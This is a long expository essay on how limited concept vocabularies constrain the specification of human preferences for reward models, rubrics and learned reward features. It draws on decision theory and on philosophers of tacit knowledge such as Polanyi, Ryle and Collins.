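# When human concept vocabularies are too poor to specify what people want

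## Preferences, features and the words for them

People can often rank two outcomes without being able to say what makes one better. This becomes a practical problem when another person or a machine, such as a language model, has to act on the ranking. The usual solution is to list named qualities, such as "accurate", "polite" and "short", perhaps with a weight for each. Economists and decision analysts have used such lists for decades, and developers now use them to grade and train AI systems. But a list can include only the qualities its writer has words for. Philosophers have long argued over how much of what people want is lost when they put it into words, and researchers have more recently begun to measure the loss.

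A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether or not the person can give a reason. A feature is any property of an option that can take a value. A concept is a feature that people have a word or short phrase for and can recognise in particular cases. The concept vocabulary is the finite set of concepts people can use to say what they want. The residual is the part of a person's preferences that the listed concepts do not account for.

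Suppose three features determine which condolence letters a reader prefers. The reader has words for two of them, warmth (w) and brevity (b). The third, s, is a quality the reader always responds to but has no word for; "sincere" and "tactful" are close, but both are wrong. The value of a letter to the reader is u = 2w + b + 3s. Letter A is warm and long and lacks s, so (w, b, s) = (1, 0, 0) and u = 2. Letter B is cool and short and has s, so (w, b, s) = (0, 1, 1) and u = 4, and the reader prefers it to A.

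When asked what makes a good letter, the reader truthfully answers "warmth, and to a lesser degree brevity", or 2w + b. This gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, so an assistant working from that answer picks A. The answer is true and its weights are right, but the reader prefers B because A leads by only one point on the listed features and trails by three on the unlisted one.

### Preferences as weighted features

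The formula for the letters comes partly from economics and partly from decision analysis. In an older model of the consumer, people have preferences over goods. Lancaster (1976), in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, a reprint of a 1966 article, proposed instead that goods have characteristics in fixed proportions and that people care about those characteristics. Polisson, in *Goods Versus Characteristics*, counts both models as central to empirical work in applied microeconomics. The characteristics model is attractive partly because it can be applied to new goods. Someone who knows how a driver weighs fuel use against legroom can predict how that driver will rank a car that is not yet on sale.

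Decision analysts wanted to help people choose between airport sites or medical treatments, where several aims conflict. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's book of 1976 became a standard reference for their method, multiattribute utility, and Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, had set out the core of it a year earlier. The analyst picks attributes x₁ to xₙ, finds a utility function for each one on a scale from zero to one, and asks questions that fix a scaling constant k for each. The simplest way to combine them is a sum:

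u(x) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

The letter formula has this form. Dividing its weights by six gives constants of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, which add up to one and leave every ranking unchanged.

A sum is valid only under certain conditions. Preferential independence requires that the trade-off between two attributes stay the same whatever the levels of the others. Utility independence requires that a person's preferences among gambles on a single attribute stay the same whatever the levels of the others. Keeney's theorem covers three or more attributes. If one of them is utility independent of the rest, and each pair containing it is preferentially independent of the remaining attributes, then the utility function must be either the sum above or a particular product form. Eisenführ, Weber and Langer (2010) give a similar warning about the additive model in their textbook. The conditions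 can fail for the letters. Perhaps warmth without s reads as gush and counts against a letter, while warmth with s counts in its favour. Then no single weight on warmth is correct, because the effect of warmth depends on a feature that has no name.

Keeney also describes an early test of the approach. Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots about the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and fuel left at touchdown. They built a utility function for each pilot, then compared its predictions with the pilot's choices between forty pairs of situations. They judged the match satisfactory. But all three attributes had names and units, and the experimenters held every other relevant factor at a standard level, so the test provides little evidence about what the three attributes leave out.

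Robotics adopted the same arithmetic. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still defines a robot's reward as weights times features, summed over the states the robot passes through. The features may come from a designer, from training or from a language model given a description of the task.

### Learning the score from comparisons

People find it hard to state how much weight they give each feature, but fairly easy to say which of two things they like better. Reward models make use of this by learning from human comparisons to give each response a score. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces their origins through utility theory to the seventeenth century. In the procedure it describes, developers collect pairwise choices from many workers, fit the reward model to them, and then train a language model to produce text that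 scores highly.

The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every option has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person choosing B over A depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(B over A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

With the true letter scores, the gap is 2 and the formula predicts that the reader will choose B about 88 per cent of the time. With the scores from the list, the gap is −1 and the prediction drops to 27 per cent. Adding ten points to every letter's score would change neither prediction. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant.

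Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). When the reader picks B, the penalty is about 0.13 under the true scores and 1.31 under the list. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences, and concludes that pairwise accuracy on held-out comparisons is one of the proper tests, since the raw score has no absolute meaning.

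Pairwise accuracy is the share of two-option comparisons in which a method picks the option the person picked. Random guessing gives 50 per cent. Lambert and colleagues put the agreement between people and the reward models of 2020 to 2022 at roughly 60 to 75 per cent. A method can score in that range even if it omits the feature with the largest weight, as the list without s does. Each of the three letter features can be present or absent, so there are eight possible letters and 28 pairs. The reader is indifferent in one pair. In the other 27, the list without s picks the right letter 18 times, picks the wrong one 5 times and ties 4 times. If a coin toss settles the ties, its expected accuracy is 74 per cent.

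AUC suits cases where people sort options into two groups instead of comparing pairs. It is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is again equivalent to guessing. If the reader keeps the three of the eight letters that are worth four points or more, the list without s has an AUC of 0.70.

A reward model takes the text of the letters as input rather than named features, so with enough comparisons it might learn s, though people would still have no word for it. Rubrics and concept bottleneck models rely on named concepts. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a grader uses to mark a response. Each criterion is typically a single statement that is true or false of the response. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) requires this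 format. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then computes its output from those concepts alone. If either were built for the letter reader, it would be limited to the list without s, unless its designer added an unnamed channel beside the concepts.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who disagree about whether words can capture what someone wants are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether finitely many features are enough to reproduce the person's preferences, whether those features have names, or whether the person knows which ones matter. For the letter reader, three features are enough by assumption, and one of them has no name. The reader may or may not have noticed that anything besides warmth and brevity affects their preferences.

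Colour is a real case where a short list of features can specify what people lack the words for. Under fixed viewing conditions, three numbers determine how any uniform patch will look to a person with ordinary vision, but that person can tell apart far more shades than they can name.

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) doubt that any list of features a designer writes in advance is enough. The space of possible reward functions has infinitely many dimensions, so a finite set of features covers only part of it, and they stress that a more powerful rule for combining those features does not recover the rest. In the example, no function of w and b can separate two letters that differ only in s. Whether human preferences need all of that space is a separate question.

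Having a word for a concept also doesn't mean the concept is fully specified. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that treating concepts such as helpfulness as features of a utility function oversimplifies them. To judge whether a paper is novel, someone has to compare it with what is already known in its field, and to judge whether an act is helpful, they have to work out what the other person was trying to do. Both words stand for procedures that nobody has written down in full.

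In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested whether people know what matters to them. They asked business students to list their objectives for an important decision, then to tick every relevant objective on a master list. In the first study, 62 students thinking about the choice of a business school ticked 13.6 objectives on average, 7.6 of which they had failed to list. Seventy-one per cent had missed at least one of their own top five. In another study, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to think and still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked.

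The internship study partly addresses the worry that people given a ready-made list will tick whatever sounds sensible. When the students later rated their objectives from 1 to 9, the researchers included a bogus one about mentoring other employees, which averaged 2.9. The objectives the students had overlooked averaged 6.8, close to the 7.4 for those they had produced themselves. Every overlooked objective had a plain English name, so the problem was recall, which a checklist can fix. A checklist does not help with s, which belongs with tacit knowledge, which people use in judging but do not, or cannot, put into words.

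### Four ways a vocabulary falls short

The simplest shortfall is a missing concept, as with s. A model usually compensates for it with the concepts it has. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the true preferences lie outside what a Bradley–Terry model can express, training settles on the closest approximation the model can express. Suppose a model has features only for warmth and brevity, and every letter with s in its training data is short while every letter without s is long. The model will learn 2w + 4b, which predicts the reader's choices perfectly until a curt letter without s arrives. The model scores that letter at 4 and the reader scores it at 1. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) documents this kind of mistake in a robot. People were teaching it to keep away from their bodies, for which it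 had no feature. It inferred that they wanted it to keep away from a laptop, and further demonstrations made it more certain. Although English has a word for "body", the feature missing from the robot's list had the same effect on learning as a missing word would.

A concept can also exist but be too coarse. "Warmth" might cover both affection for the dead and sympathy for the bereaved, so a reader who wants only the sympathy will like some letters much more than others that are equally "warm". *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) gives an example from a study of nine developers who were grading a language model's attempts to extract names from tweets. All of them had a criterion against hashtags. One developer meant that the output should leave out any brand mentioned only as a hashtag, while another wanted the brand name without the symbol. Both received the same automatic check, which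 looked for the hashtag character and matched only one developer's grades. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), a method for deriving criteria from experts' comments, addresses coarseness first. It sharpens the boundaries of existing criteria and adds a new one only when a recurring concern fits none of them.

Sometimes a person has all the concepts they need but cannot state the rule for combining them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person can name both considerations but may not know how much of one they would trade for the other, and may be unable to call either option better. Even when people do strike a balance, a utility function represents the result without the reasons for it.

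People may also choose by a rule that no score can represent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that preferences can form a cycle when different attributes dominate different comparisons. For example, a reader might choose the warmer of two letters when their warmth differs by two points or more, and the shorter one otherwise. If three letters have warmth of 3, 2 and 1 and brevity of 1, 2 and 3, this reader prefers the second to the first and the third to the second for brevity, but the first to the third for warmth. No assignment of scores to the letters can reproduce these choices, although the reader could explain the rule in a sentence. So if a weighted sum of attributes fails to fit someone's preferences, that does not by itself show that they lack the words to describe them.

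Finally, a person's criteria may change as they see more cases. Five of the nine developers in *Who Validates the Validators?* wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they accepted those in which most entries were proper nouns. The paper calls this criteria drift and argues that more time would probably not end it, because the criteria depended on the outputs under review. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) builds this kind of change into training by adding to the rubric as comparisons reveal new errors.

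*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that evaluators extended their criteria after seeing outputs, and asks whether they had learned something about what they wanted or were reacting to those particular texts. Showing different outputs to similar people would help to decide. If they are discovering criteria they already had, their criteria should converge.

Much larger data suggest that some of the movement is in how demanding people are. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1.26 million blind votes on pairs of unchanged language models, cast on a public comparison site between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most votes were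 cast. A criterion such as "good enough" therefore became outdated within months, while preferences, meaning here how people ranked the models, held steady.

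## What a finite list of features can represent

Even a list with one feature can represent all of a person's preferences if they fit a utility function, because the utility is itself a feature. For the letter reader, that feature is u, which runs from 0 to 6. Anyone who could determine u from a letter would rank all eight letters correctly without considering warmth, brevity or s.

But the only name for u is "how much this reader likes the letter", so an assistant that had to maximise it would need to ask the reader about every draft. A list of features is useful only if someone else can recognise them in new cases, so the difficulty is in finding names that make this possible.

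A utility function exists only for some preferences. The usual conditions, which *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) sets out, are that preferences be complete and transitive (infinite sets of options need a further technical condition). In the paper's example of incompleteness, a consumer chooses between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges. If the consumer prefers neither bundle, and still prefers neither after an apple is added to one of them, then the consumer is not indifferent, and a single number per bundle cannot represent these preferences. For any finite set of options, a finite list of scores for each option can represent incomplete preferences if one option counts as better only when it is at least as high on every score and higher on at least one, although the scores may not correspond to anything meaningful.

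### How many options a list can tell apart

A yes-or-no concept divides options into two groups. Two concepts make at most four groups, and n concepts make at most 2ⁿ, since each option is described by a string of n yeses and noes. A rule that uses only these descriptions must treat options with the same string alike.

Ten yes-or-no concepts allow 1,024 cells and thirty allow more than a billion, but the divisions must also fall where the preferences do. Warmth and brevity split the eight letters into four cells of two, and the letters in each cell differ in s, which is worth three points to the reader. Four of the 27 pairs in which the reader has a preference lie inside a cell, where no rule based on warmth and brevity can do better than chance. Between cells, 2w + b already favours the letter that the reader more often prefers, so no rule based on these two concepts can exceed its accuracy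 of 74 per cent.

The same limit applies to features without names. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before scoring it, so responses with the same embedding get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) separates the error this causes from the error of averaging over annotators who disagree.

Adding up points loses further distinctions. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) counts the possible profiles for graded criteria by multiplying the number of levels on each criterion, so five criteria with five levels each allow 3,125 profiles. The total score distinguishes all of them only if no two have the same weighted sum. Ten yes-or-no criteria of equal weight allow 1,024 profiles but only 11 totals.

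Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a model from exam statistics that estimates one underlying quality from the whole pattern of passes and fails. A small language model trained on the resulting rewards scored 1.7 points higher across four sets of tasks than the same model trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The approach assumes that each criterion becomes easier to meet as quality rises, which is not always true.

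### A reward that every weighted sum misses

A theorem in a paper on reward modelling appears to turn these limits into a general failure. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, consider options that arrive at random from some population. The criteria c₁ to cₙ are then random variables, and so is the true reward R. An affine combination of the criteria is a weighted sum plus a constant:

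α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + αₙcₙ + β

By their Theorem 5, for any finite set of criteria there is a reward R, with positive variance, that is uncorrelated with every such combination. The best prediction of R from the criteria is then the average of R, with a mean squared error of Var(R), the same error a grader would get by ignoring the criteria.

The proof is short. Subtract from each criterion its mean, which changes no covariance. Then treat random variables as vectors, with E[XY] as the inner product, so that X and Y are perpendicular when E[XY] = 0. The constant 1 and the n centred criteria span at most n + 1 dimensions. If the population of options allows more dimensions than that, some reward g lies outside the span. Let ĝ be the affine combination closest to g, and let R = g − ĝ. R isn't zero, because g is outside the span. It is perpendicular to everything in the span, because otherwise some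 other combination would be closer to g. Being perpendicular to 1 gives R a mean of zero, and being perpendicular to the criteria makes it uncorrelated with them. For any affine combination R̂,

E[(R − R̂)²] = Var(R) − 2E[RR̂] + E[R̂²] = Var(R) + E[R̂²]

This is smallest when R̂ = 0, where it equals Var(R).

So R is what a regression leaves over, and the leftovers of a regression are always uncorrelated with the variables that went into it.

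Suppose there are four equally likely letters: warm and long, warm and short, cool and long, cool and short. Let c₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1) record warmth and c₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1) record length. This time the reader thinks a warm letter should be long and a cool one short, so R = (1, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying c₁ by R, letter by letter, gives 1, −1, 1 and −1, which average zero. Multiplying c₂ by R gives 1, 1, −1 and −1, which also average zero. Whatever weights an assistant puts on warmth and length, it will pick the right letter in two of the four comparisons where the reader has a preference, counting ties as half, which is no better than guessing.

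Yet R = c₁ × c₂. The two criteria put every letter in its own cell, so they contain all the information needed, and the reader could explain the preference in a few words by saying that the length should suit the warmth. Only the rule for combining the concepts is missing. The exam-style model of Yazdani and colleagues would not help, because warmth is as common among the bad letters as among the good ones.

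Some rubrics already allow products of criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sorts the criteria of an ordinary rubric into groups and gives credit for a group only when every criterion in it holds. This is the same as multiplying the criteria, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A group containing "warm" and "long" would reward the warm, long letter but neither of the mismatched ones, and a second group containing "cool" and "short" would complete the rule.

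Any rule for n yes-or-no concepts can be written as a weighted sum of their products, with up to 2ⁿ weights. For twenty concepts, a weighted sum of the concepts alone needs 21 numbers, including the constant, while the most general rule needs 1,048,576. So a person could have a word for every relevant concept and still have no practical way to state the rule.

### How far the theorem reaches

If the n criteria are independent, meaning that none is an affine combination of the others, the proof needs at least n + 2 options to leave a spare dimension. Four letters and two criteria just meet this condition, and R is then the only such reward, up to scale. With three letters, any reward could be fitted exactly by some weighted sum of two independent criteria. A prompt has so many possible answers that the condition nearly always holds in practice.

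The restriction to affine combinations matters more, but the counting limit leads to a stronger result. If a cell contains two options, no rule, linear or otherwise, can represent a reward that varies only within cells. The feature s is such a reward when all eight letters are equally likely, because half the letters in each cell have it.

Neither result shows that what people want is like R or s. Although every list misses some reward, any given reward can be captured by a list that contains only that reward. To show that no list can specify what people want, someone would have to show empirically that no list of nameable features captures their actual preferences. Gupta and colleagues offer their theorems as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of how such criteria perform in complex real settings.

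A later survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), is less careful. It cites the theorem and concludes that as tasks diversify, the probability that a fixed rubric stays aligned with the true reward "approaches zero", however carefully someone designs it. The theorem contains no probability over rewards, so this conclusion needs an extra assumption. It would be enough to assume that rewards point in every direction equally often. With N equally likely options, n independent criteria would then account on average for n/(N − 1) of a reward's variance, which is 1 per cent for ten criteria and 1,001 options. This share goes to zero as N grows.

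But there is little reason to think human preferences scatter like that. Nearly all readers of recipes, contracts and condolence letters want to understand what they are reading, even though they differ in many other ways. If the rewards for different tasks use the same set of features, the list doesn't have to get longer, no matter how many tasks are added. The survey also uses the theorem to argue that rubrics are better than reward models that give a single score. That is a strange use of the theorem, because it is about lists of criteria failing to capture a reward that is itself a single score.

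*Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) similarly claims that any rubric for creative writing with finitely many dimensions will in principle under-represent what it measures, an idea it takes from the psychometrician Samuel Messick. The one-entry list is a counterexample to this claim if the claim is taken literally. The paper's better argument is that a good new work can have value on dimensions the rubric's designer never anticipated, which is an objection to fixing the list in advance, whatever its length.

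### Criteria written for each prompt

Gupta and colleagues propose to remedy this by not fixing the list in advance. Their system, CARMO, uses a language model to write criteria for each prompt, then scores each response on those criteria and takes a weighted sum. In their example, a student asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe. A reward model that has learned to associate bullet points with thoroughness will favour a shallow outline, but criteria written for this request can include depth of explanation.

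CARMO usually helped in tests, but not always. With GPT-4o as the judge, it agreed with human choices 93.3 per cent of the time on a benchmark of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 91.4 per cent for Prometheus, an evaluation method with predefined rubrics, and 88.5 per cent for a standard judging prompt. On the harder chat questions of another benchmark, RewardBench, CARMO raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 62.8 to 85.7 per cent compared with a prompt without criteria, but lowered GPT-4's from 80.2 to 78.0 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 73.9 to 69.2. All of these models are now old. Results were better when the model wrote the criteria once and applied them to every response than when it wrote new ones for each response. Even so, the criteria are randomly sampled, so two runs on the same prompt may use different ones.

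The theorem still applies to this remedy. For any one prompt, CARMO uses a weighted sum of finitely many criteria, so some reward over the responses to that prompt is uncorrelated with that sum. The paper's claim that new criteria can avoid the problem is an informal conjecture. It rests on the idea that a system that can keep adding features can in principle find one that correlates with the reward, though nothing guarantees that it will.

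Such a system still has a finite vocabulary if one counts every short piece of text it could use as a criterion. With 50,000 words to choose from, there are at most about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty words, far more than a person could write or check. CARMO then amounts to one enormous fixed list whose weights change with the prompt and are nearly all zero. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes human judgment similarly, as a set of interpretable dimensions whose weights depend on the comparison, ideally close to one for those that matter and close to zero for the rest.

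This flexibility can supply a missing rule. A language model could write "the length suits the warmth" as a criterion, which would add to the list the product that no weighted sum could represent. It can't add s this way unless some phrase happens to identify s. Writing new criteria for each prompt makes better use of the concepts that language already has but doesn't add new ones.

### Separating a missing rule from a missing concept

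A standard identity, the law of total variance, separates the two kinds of failure. Let C stand for the values of all the listed concepts together. Then

Var(R) = Var(E[R|C]) + E[Var(R|C)]

E[R|C] is the average reward in each cell, which is the best prediction any rule can make from the list. The first term is the variance this prediction accounts for. The second term, the residual, is the average variance within the cells, which no rule based on the listed concepts can reduce. If a weighted sum does worse than E[R|C], the extra error comes from the rule.

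Each feature is present in half of the eight letters, so its variance is 1/4. The total variance is (2² + 1² + 3²)/4 = 3.5. Warmth and brevity account for 1.25 of this, and s accounts for 2.25. The table compares this case with two others.

| Case | Best weighted sum explains | A better rule adds | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight letters equally likely | 1.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Same reader, but every short letter has s and no long one does | 5 | 0 | 0 |
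| Four letters whose length should suit their warmth | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first case, the list has a pairwise accuracy of 74 per cent but accounts for only 36 per cent of the variance, because the two measures are on different scales. The second case is the misleading training data from the previous section. Brevity predicts s perfectly in that data, so the residual is zero until someone writes a curt letter without s. The residual therefore depends on the person, the list and the options, and optimising a response can change the residual by producing options that were rare before.

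The identity requires rewards on a numerical scale. Bradley–Terry scores qualify because their arbitrary added constant does not affect variance. In real data, a person's inconsistency also adds to the second term. Later sections cover how large that term is for real judges and how much of it is noise.

### Features learned without names

A model can also learn a finite list of features from people's choices without anyone naming them. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, start from the assumption that different people weigh the same features differently. The reward that person h gets from response y to prompt x is

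r_h(x, y) = w_h1 φ₁(x, y) + w_h2 φ₂(x, y) + … + w_hd φ_d(x, y)

Everyone shares the same features φ, but each person has their own weights w_h. A language model computes the features, and according to the paper, they may be unknown even to the person whose preferences they describe.

Developers first collect comparisons from many raters, tagged by who made each choice, and fit the features and all the raters' weights together, using the same kind of penalty as for an ordinary reward model. For each new person, the developers freeze the features and fit only that person's d weights, a small logistic regression that needs a few dozen comparisons. Raters never have to explain anything, but the method needs many of them. The paper's bound on the gap between training error and true error shrinks toward zero as the number of raters grows. If that number is fixed, the bound stays above zero even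 with unlimited comparisons from each rater.

To test the model, Barreto and colleagues invented users whose preferences they knew exactly. They defined 13 features that a program can compute from a text, including its length, its share of adverbs, its alliteration and its use of synonyms for words in the prompt. Each user liked or disliked each feature, which allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different users. They trained the model on the choices of only 60 of these users, from which it learned 32 features of its own. They then measured how well it predicted the choices of 500 new users.

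It was right 70.5 per cent of the time after 10 comparisons from a new user, 76.6 per cent after 30, and 79.0 per cent after 90. A reward model that ignored differences between users reached 62.6 per cent. Refitting only that model's last layer to each new user raised this to just 62.9 per cent, although the layer had 1,024 features. The number of features mattered less than how the model had learned them. They came from training on everyone's pooled choices, and apparently had lost much of what distinguishes one user from another.

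The experiment shows that a model can recover much of a hidden list of features from choices alone. It can't show that human preferences have such a list, because the researchers built one into their simulated users. All 13 features had names, which the researchers withheld from the model. A second experiment came somewhat closer to real people. It used public reward models, each trained on human choices, as the users, with eight for one dataset and ten for another. The researchers kept only the examples on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority, and predicted each model's choices using features learned from the others. After 50 comparisons, the method matched or beat both alternatives in most cases. Each reward model averages over many people, so the test provides little evidence about the quirks of any one person.

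Other groups developed nearly the same design at the same time. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on one version, low-rank reward modelling (LoRe), which also represents each annotator by a short list of weights on shared features. In LoRe the weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so it can't directly represent a person who dislikes a feature that others like.

The learned features are hard to name afterwards because the training data constrain only their weighted sums. Suppose a model has learned separate features for warmth and brevity, and someone replaces them with their sum and their difference. With suitably adjusted weights, the new model gives every letter the same reward for each person as before, so no number of comparisons could favour one pair of features over the other. Barreto and colleagues suggest that each learned feature can be interpreted as a criterion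 that people use, but a feature may instead be a blend of several things that people have words for, or of those things and something like s.

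## Why people may know what they want and be unable to say it

Several philosophers have tried to explain how someone can respond reliably to a quality without being able to say what it is. They disagree about what the obstacle is, and so about whether a larger vocabulary would remove it.

### Recognising a face

The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi opened *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". His first example was that people can pick out a face they know from a million others, yet usually cannot say how they do it.

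Polanyi's explanation is about attention. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he distinguishes focal awareness, which is of the object a person is attending to, from subsidiary awareness, which is of the clues they rely on to do so. A woman who spots her brother on a railway platform attends to him, relying on the set of his eyes and the width of his jaw without attending to either. Polanyi had argued in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that people can report what they attend to, but are unsure or entirely ignorant of the things they rely on only to attend to something else.

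Turning her attention to the clues might not help. Gestalt psychologists had shown that people see the parts of a whole differently when the parts are isolated, and Polanyi concludes that attending wholly to one part destroys its meaning. If she stares at her brother's jaw, she loses sight of what it adds to the face. A reader who searches a condolence letter for s word by word may lose it in the same way.

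Polanyi raises an objection to his own claim. Police forces had begun to show witnesses a large collection of pictured noses, mouths and other parts, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, so people can communicate much of what they know about a face. He answers that before seeing the pictures, the witness already knew more than they could tell, and that they still cannot say how they match a remembered nose to a pictured one. That is true, but the pictures are in effect a new vocabulary for faces, and his answer concedes that witnesses can use it to communicate something they could not put into words.

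Software can now match faces too. FaceNet, which Google researchers published in 2015, turns a photograph of a face into 128 numbers. If the numbers for two photographs are close enough, it classes them as the same person. It was right about 99.6 per cent of the time on a standard test, so a finite list of features is enough for this task, as it is for colour. But the features were learned from millions of photographs and have no names, and we can't tell from them which clues the woman on the platform relies on.

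Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks whether Polanyi meant that people can't put all of their knowledge into words at any one time, or that some of it can never be put into words. Polanyi's account of attention supports only the first reading. Nobody can attend to every clue while recognising a face, but someone could work out the clues afterwards, one at a time, perhaps by altering photographs and seeing which changes spoil the likeness.

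### Applying a rule

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Gilbert Ryle (1946) imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent learns to recite them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to follow it. A further rule about when to use each maxim would not help, since he would have to apply that rule too. To make a sensible move, he must be able to apply some rule without consulting another.

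Ryle takes a second version from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but fails to see that the conclusion follows from them. The teacher adds a new premise, that if the others are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this and still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. However many premises the teacher adds, the pupil only has more statements to accept, and he lacks the ability to infer one from others.

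The same regress occurs with rubrics. "The letter should be tactful" is useful to a grader who can recognise tact. For a grader who can't, the rubric's writer could add that a tactful letter avoids the details of the death, then add that it may mention them if the family has spoken about them openly, and then define "openly". At some point the grader has to recognise a case without further instructions.

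Ryle says it is always possible in principle, if not in practice, to state why a skilled person tends to succeed. He mentions Izaak Walton and Mrs Beeton as people who extracted the principles of fishing and cookery, and he thought of such principles as aids for beginners. Later in the lecture he says that experts in fields such as tactics or literary style can't tell us what they know and can only show it. The two remarks are compatible if "telling" means handing over the skill, since someone could memorize all of Mrs Beeton's recipes and still cook badly.

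So the regress proves that a list can't replace the ability to apply it, but not that the list must leave something out. How much this matters depends on who will use the list. A grader who speaks the language and has received condolence letters already has most of the ability needed to apply "tactful".

Ryle's view was standard for decades. Then Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in "Knowing How" (2001) that know-how is knowledge of a fact. On their account, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that this is a way to do it. In one reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, Ryle's regress argument needs two premises. The first is that people use know-how whenever they act. The second is that to use knowledge of a fact, they must first contemplate the fact, which is itself an act. Stanley and Williamson reply that the first premise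 holds only for intentional acts. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. If people can contemplate a fact without intending to, contemplation needs no know-how, and the regress stops. Carl Ginet had already rejected the second premise. Someone leaving a room shows that they know how the door opens by turning the knob and pushing, without putting the thought to themselves.

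Others have revised the regress argument to avoid these replies. Brian Weatherson's version concerns intelligent performances, intentional or not. Applying the right maxim to a situation can be intelligent even when nobody decides to apply it, which returns the discussion to Ryle's chess player.

The harder objection to Stanley and Williamson is that knowing the fact doesn't seem to be enough for knowing how. A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes this true statement but would still drown in deep water. Stanley and Williamson answer that the beginner grasps the fact only as an observer, while a swimmer grasps it under what philosophers call a practical mode of presentation. Critics have found this notion obscure or suspected that it is Ryle's know-how under another name. Glick (2015), in *Practical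 modes of presentation*, argues that it can't solve the problem.

Stanley later tried to manage without it. He suggested that a beginner knows only how they could swim after training, and needs to know how they can swim in their present physical state. Glick's counterexample is Mary, a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how to swim while her body stays the same. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim right now, but she would still drown.

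This dispute matters less than one might expect to someone trying to write down what they want. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that know-how is knowledge of a fact, their statement of that fact uses the word "this" in place of a description, and "this is a way to write a good letter" is of little use to anyone who can't see the letter. Carlotta Pavese's version of their view is more useful. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, she compares a practical guise to a computer program, which breaks a task down into steps that the system can already carry out. By that standard, "use no adjectives" is a complete instruction for almost any writer or machine, while "strike no false notes" is complete only for someone who can already recognize a false note.

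### Secrets, bodies and societies

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that philosophers have failed to distinguish several obstacles to making tacit knowledge explicit. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he sorts this knowledge by obstacle and asks in each case whether people could overcome the obstacle.

Collins calls tacit knowledge relational when it is tacit for no deep reason. People keep secrets, or don't realise what their listener needs to hear, or haven't noticed what matters in their own practice. In the 1970s, Collins watched a physicist, Bob Harrison, build a new kind of laser. Harrison knew that the leads from the capacitors to the electrodes had to be short, but the laser didn't work with leads he considered short. Eventually he hung the heavy capacitors upside down in a steel frame so that their terminals almost touched the electrode. Physicists later understood that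 the inductance of the leads was what mattered, and they could then replace "short", which was too coarse a concept, with a maximum length of eight inches. The business students who failed to list their own objectives in the study by Bond, Carlson and Keeney also had relational tacit knowledge, since a checklist was enough to bring it out.

People can write down any single piece of relational knowledge, but not all of it at once, because no one can know everything that every listener lacks and writing takes work. Collins's example is an old warehouseman who can find any part on request but couldn't list the stock. A firm can replace him with numbered racks and a catalogue if it thinks the expense is worthwhile.

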